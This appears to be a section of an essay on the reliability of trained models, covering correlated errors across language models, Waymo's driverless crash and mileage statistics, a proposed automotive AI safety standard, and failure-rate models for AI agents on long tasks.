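Designers might tolerate a high miss rate if a second model could catch the first one's misses. If two networks each miss 1% of signs and their misses are independent, both would miss only one sign in 10,000. Copies of one network share all their misses, so the second network would have to be trained differently or come from a different developer. Most of the recent measurements of how much separately developed models have in common were made on language models.

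*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two sign detectors each missed 1% of signs and their misses were that strongly correlated, 0.77% of signs would get past both, so adding the second detector would remove less than a quarter of the misses. This is like a beta factor of 77%, while the checklist in IEC 61508 gives sensors at most 10%. Forecasting questions may exaggerate the problem, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

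Models also make the same errors on questions with settled answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Weak models can lower a vote's accuracy, but a majority vote of 15 independent models, each right 70% of the time, would score about 95%.

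Better models may not solve the problem of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Choosing models that differ from one another helps. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used the outputs of 38 models to estimate how similarly they produce text. The more similar models tended to fail together, and groups chosen for their differences gave more correct answers by majority vote than groups chosen to match them in ability. But greater diversity is still far from independence, and a safety calculation requires a measure of the gap. For object detectors, *Reliability Characterization for N-version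 Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures that count individual objects, which is the right level of detail for checking whether two networks miss the same pedestrian.

### Miles without a driver

Driverless cars now provide a large record of trained models at work. In 2016, before any such record existed, Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* calculated how many miles the cars would need to drive to demonstrate their reliability. It used 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

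| What the cars would have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles.

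By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the 275 million required. But that figure applies only if nobody dies, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 fatality rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance.

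The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had on the same streets (roughly 183 instead of 1,024), and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death (about three instead of 58). These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but an independent study supports the general result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a safety institute funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The result depends partly on the researchers' judgment of which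 crashes a person would have reported.

These figures describe a whole car, which can ask remote staff for help, and they include crashes that other drivers caused, so none of them is the failure rate of a trained model. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with little or no snow.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported crashes, many of them minor, between June 2025 and April 2026, across three software versions and four cities. Its mileage estimates imply about 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. A crash rate averaged over all versions and cities may therefore be a poor estimate for any particular one.

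Waymo argues that combining the versions is justified because researchers do the same for other safety technology and because splitting the data would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but the combined data don't show that the next version will be as safe. Waymo says it evaluates each new release separately before approving it.

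How soon analysts could detect a bad release from the road record depends on the type of harm. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars covered about 3.5 million miles a week in the four cities. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about 38 in eight weeks instead of 19, and analysts would probably notice. A single version would have to stay unchanged for a year and a half to cover 275 million miles.

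Bayesian methods can reduce the test distance required by adding evidence from before the road tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends them to records with a few failures and to changes of version or environment. However, assessors cannot argue here that the program may be perfect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect self-driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

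### One failure per 10,000 hours

A new standards project aims to turn a limit for the whole car into limits for its AI components, a step that ISO 21448 leaves vague. According to the German-language news report *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (September 2026), Chinese and American experts will lead the project jointly, with participants from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives the limit for autonomous driving as one incident per 10,000 operating hours. The standard is meant to divide this limit among AI subsystems in different driving scenarios.

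The limit is ten times the upper end of the SIL 1 range. Whether it is strict enough depends on what counts as an incident, which the news report does not define. At 25 miles per hour, 10,000 hours is 250,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, and Waymo's cars have one about every 1.5 million. The limit roughly matches the human rate if "incident" means an injury crash, but it is much stricter if the term includes every wrong decision that another part of the car corrects.

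Dividing the limit among subsystems is simple when every subsystem has to work. Four subsystems could each fail once per 40,000 hours, and the total would stay within the limit even if their failures sometimes coincided. It is harder when designers allow one subsystem a higher failure rate because another backs it up, since they then have to know how many errors the two share.

Smaller limits also take longer to verify. The whole car would need 30,000 failure-free hours for 95% confidence, but each of the four subsystems would need 120,000. A hundred cars running continuously could log those hours in 50 days, but would have to start again after retraining.

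### AI agents on long tasks

Language models that work as agents carry out many steps on their own. Because this work cannot be counted in images or miles, researchers measure an agent's success against the time a person would need for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time.

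Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. This gives the same exponential law that engineers use for hardware. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This pattern would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks that all had to succeed and the agent rarely recovered from mistakes.

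In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here S(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate (or "hazard") is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. In the analysis, k was below 1 for every agent, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

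The two laws agree about the middle of the curve and disagree about the ends. These are their predictions for the best agent in the original study, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes:

| Chance of success | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 51 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 50% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 7.3 hours |

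METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which lies between the two. A third curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. The 99% horizons matter most for safety, and Ord concludes that they are "deeply uncertain".

The failure rate may also only appear to fall. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. The mixture of transmitters from a good and a bad batch produced a falling failure rate in the same way.

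Running each task several times can help distinguish between the explanations. If an agent's failure rate on a task is constant, succeeding four times in a row at a 15-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at an hour-long version. The horizon for four successes should then be a quarter of the horizon for one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for four successes was shorter than the horizon for one by a factor of only about 2.3. Taken at face value, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

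That reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two openly available models. Every time, doubling the number of steps requested made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The tasks were artificial, so the result may not hold for METR's tasks, but it undermines any failure rate per minute that ignores the length of the whole task.

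*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives more support to Ord's original idea. It tested nine models on tasks of increasing length, and a constant chance of failure per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The only alternatives it compared were straight lines and sudden drops, so it could not have detected a gradually falling failure rate. In the other eight combinations, success held steady and then fell sharply, and strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length. Tests on shorter tasks would have shown a very low failure rate for these models without revealing the later drop.
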